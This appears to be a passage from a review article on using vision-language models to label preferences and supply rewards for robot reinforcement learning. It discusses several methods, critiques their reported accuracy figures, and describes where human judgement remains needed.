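Much of this work builds on RL-VLM-F, which Yufei Wang and colleagues published in 2024. It uses a vision-language model to compare single images instead of clips. The model first describes and compares the images, then a second prompt asks it to turn that text into a label.

A single image can show that a drawer is open but not that the robot yanked it. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore gave Google's Gemini the first, middle and last frames of each clip. Gemini's labels matched the benchmark's about 70% of the time on three simulated tasks and 81% on a fourth. Policies trained directly on Gemini's labels succeeded in 70% of attempts on average, compared with 78% for policies trained on the benchmark's own labels and 52% for policies trained only to copy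 the recordings.

Gemini wasn't much quicker than a person. It took about 10 hours to label 10,000 pairs, or 3.6 seconds each, while the contractors in 2017 took 3 to 5 seconds. Its advantages are that engineers can run many queries at once and nobody has to watch the clips.

### Two judges and a shuffled order

In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o made different mistakes with pictures than with numbers. In one pair of attempts, both robot arms failed to open a door, but only one had moved steadily towards the handle. GPT-4o detected this from a list of positions but not from the pictures. In another pair, one gripper had taken hold of the hinge side of the door. This was clear in the pictures, but GPT-4o rated the two attempts equal when given the numbers.

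PRIMT therefore uses both kinds of input:

1. A program picks out key frames, such as pauses and sudden changes of movement, and writes out the robot's states and actions as text.
2. One model judges the frames and another judges the text. Each analyses both attempts, chooses one or neither, then checks its choice and gives a confidence from 0 to 1.
3. The program repeats each query several times with the clips in random order, and takes the majority answer.
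4. If the two judges agree and at least one is confident, the program accepts their label. If they disagree, it favours the image judge when the clips look very different, and the text judge when one movement is much jerkier than the other. If neither is confident, it records no preference.

The confidence in step 4 also depends on how often the repeated answers agree. If the image judge picks clip A in four of five queries, with an average stated confidence of 0.9, the program averages 0.9 with the vote share of 0.8 to get 0.85.

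Shuffling matters because a model that can't tell two clips apart may always pick whichever comes first. Its five answers would be unanimous if the order were fixed, but shuffling would usually split them and lower the confidence. All five answers still come from the same model, though, so a detail it misses in both orders will produce a unanimous wrong label.

On eight simulated tasks, PRIMT generally trained better agents than other methods that use AI labels. On two of them, its agent beat one trained on labels from the true reward. Those labels are already correct by the benchmark's standard, so the advantage likely comes from the trajectories that PRIMT also creates. A language model writes programs that produce plausible early attempts, so the first comparisons aren't all between random movements. PRIMT also makes slightly worse copies of preferred attempts, for example by delaying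 the gripper, which helps the reward model learn which step mattered.

Wang and colleagues mostly checked the models' labels against the benchmarks' reward formulas. They checked 200 pairs from a button-pressing task against human labels. The results therefore show that models can often match a known formula, which is easier than matching a person whose preferences nobody has written down.

### Saving the expert for doubtful pairs

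A faster kind of model can do most of the labelling if an expert handles the difficult cases. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ROVED that works this way. It uses an *embedding model*, which turns images and sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the image fits the sentence. ROVED scores each frame of two clips by how well it fits the goal, then labels the clip with the higher total as better. This takes less than 0.009 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for a large vision-language model.

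These labels are too crude to use alone, so ROVED checks them against the reward model's predictions, as RIME does. But in each round of 128 pairs, ROVED sends up to 32 with uncertain labels to an expert instead of ignoring them. The expert can be a person or a large vision-language model, and the expert's answers also improve the embedding model.

On individual simulated tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer expert labels. The reduction of up to 90% applies only when the embedding model has already learned a related task, such as opening a door before opening a drawer. In the best case, the second task took 2,500 expert labels instead of 25,000.

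Ghosh and colleagues call this saving cumulative, but the 90% leaves out the labels used for the first task. If each task normally took 25,000 labels, and ROVED saved half of them on the first and 90% on the second, the two together would need 15,000 instead of 50,000, a saving of 70%. The paper also describes no experiment with human raters, so the savings in people's time are still a projection.

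A more basic problem is that the expert never sees pairs on which the embedding model and the reward model agree. If both models treat a robot hand in front of an object as a grasp, ROVED will keep the wrong label. Also sending the expert a few randomly chosen pairs would give some chance of catching such errors.

### Comparisons that nobody made

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang and colleagues train a general reward model on comparisons between existing recordings. They collected over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people doing tasks by hand, and a program pairs these in three ways to make the comparisons.

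| Kind of pair | Which one counts as better | Example for the table robot |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different quality | The expert's attempt, or the one with more progress | Racking a glass beats dropping it |
| Different tasks | The attempt that fits the instruction | If the instruction is to rack a glass, racking one beats wiping the table |
| Rewound video | The original | A glass moving to the rack beats the same video with some or all of it reversed |

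To make a rewound pair, the program can play part of an expert's video forwards and then partly backwards, so that the glass approaches the rack and then moves away. This imitates a robot that undoes its own work. The model also learns to estimate progress in each frame, on the assumption that an expert makes steady progress, so the target four seconds into a ten-second demonstration is 0.4.

These pairs have the same format as human preferences, but nobody watched the rewound video and judged it worse. The program labels the original as better based only on which way the video ran, even if the expert knocked the glass against the rack on the way. Human judgement enters the data indirectly, since people gave the demonstrations and some recordings come with evaluators' scores.

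Liang and colleagues report an average gain of 14% over earlier reward models in "reward rank correlation", which measures how steadily the predicted reward rises during a successful attempt. The results table gives an ordinary correlation, not a rank correlation, of 0.94 on new recordings, against 0.88 for the best earlier model. The measure is a weak test of judgement, because a model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score.

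The other headline figure, a 32% gain in telling successful attempts from suboptimal ones, is more informative. It uses Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. The score rose from 0.50 to 0.66. If we ignore ties, this means that the model put 83% of pairs in the right order instead of 75%. (The table gives 0.64, which would make the gain 28%.)

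Adding constructed comparisons to the training data raised τ on new recordings from 0.31, when the model learned only from progress, to 0.54. Adding real failures as well raised it to 0.64. On a real robot, about 45 minutes of training with the model's rewards raised a policy's success rate at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85%, and people only had to reset the scene. With the strongest earlier reward model, the policy reached 55%.

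### Where models and human evaluators disagree

None of these results shows whether a model detects what people notice. RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides data for testing this. (*RobotArena ∞* is a different benchmark, which runs in simulation.) At each of several sites, an evaluator chooses a task and writes an instruction. Several policies then attempt the task on the same real robot from similar starting positions. Without knowing which policy is which, the evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 and says which of two attempts was better, with a short reason.

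*Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) used these videos and scores to test three reward models. GVL uses GPT-5 to assess the video frame by frame. ReWiND is trained on successful demonstrations and artificially spoiled copies of them. Dopamine is a vision-language model trained further to predict progress. Whenever two attempts at the same task had different human scores, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher total reward to the attempt with the higher human score.

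| Task | Pairs in the same order as the human scores |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72–77% |
| Turning objects to a new position, or pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using a tool | 52–62% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The models mostly erred by giving high rewards to unsafe contact, clumsy work and shortcuts that only looked like success. When a robot poured nuts onto a plate and spilled some, the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In a separate test on the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

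The percentages probably exaggerate how far the models fall short of people. Any difference in score counts, so reversing a 61 and a 60 hurts a model's result as much as reversing a 100 and a 0. A second evaluator would reverse some of those close pairs too. Close pairs would also be more common in the harder tasks if most attempts at them failed in similar ways. An evaluator who stood next to the robot may have noticed things that the video doesn't show. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better. But none of this explains why a model would reward a robot for spilling nuts in plain view.

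Tian and colleagues blame the training data, because robotics datasets consist almost entirely of successes. To test this, they gave GVL examples of bad behaviour before it judged new attempts. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed an example of how the reward should fall during a failure. Adding one raised accuracy by about 10%.

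Those last examples relied partly on people's preferences. GVL scored the same pair of attempts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores that matched the human evaluator's ranking. The descriptions also came from evaluators' comments on the tasks used in the test, so the gains could be smaller on tasks without such comments.

### Are the models less biased?

Unlike people, a model doesn't get bored or press the wrong key. Its answers to the same query still vary, as they did in *Robots in the City*, but repeating the query and averaging the answers can even this out.

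Models can also pick up raters' biases from training data. ROVED's embedding model learns from its expert, so it will also learn to ignore whatever the expert can't see. None of these studies tested whether models share people's hypothetical bias, which would be hard to test because a model makes no real choices to compare with its answers.

The models' main bias seems to be counting signs of progress as success. This could be especially harmful with generated clips, because the world model may already have made a failure look like a success.

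A bias like this affects the whole dataset. If 20 people label 20,000 pairs, some of them may notice a problem that the others miss, but a single model with a blind spot will make the same mistake in every relevant pair, and its labels will still look consistent.

Model judges also bring back part of the problem that human judgement was supposed to solve, because somebody has to put the goal into words. To have a robot sweep a cube into a hole, Luu and colleagues told Gemini that the goal was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". That is almost a hand-written reward function, and it doesn't mention speed, force or anything else on the table. A longer description might help, but it might not be enough, since the instruction about the lid did mention the bowl.

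### What people still have to judge

Models are most useful for tasks where the goal is easy to state and success is easy to see, such as opening a drawer. People are still needed to label failures that look like progress, because models are worst at judging these and human feedback has made them better at it.

People also have to answer questions about their own preferences. A model can detect that the robot's arm passed 20 centimetres from a diner's face, and may predict that most people would dislike this. But if the residents of a care home are supposed to decide how close the arm may come, predicting their answer can't replace asking them.

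Even for simple tasks, people have to check the model's labels. Suppose a model labels 20,000 pairs of clips and people then judge a random 100 of them, including pairs on which the model was confident. If they disagree with 25 of its labels, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from 17% to 34%. That range is too wide to compare two good models, but the 25 pairs are still worth watching. If most of them show a robot spilling something, the engineers can have people judge more clips of spills next.
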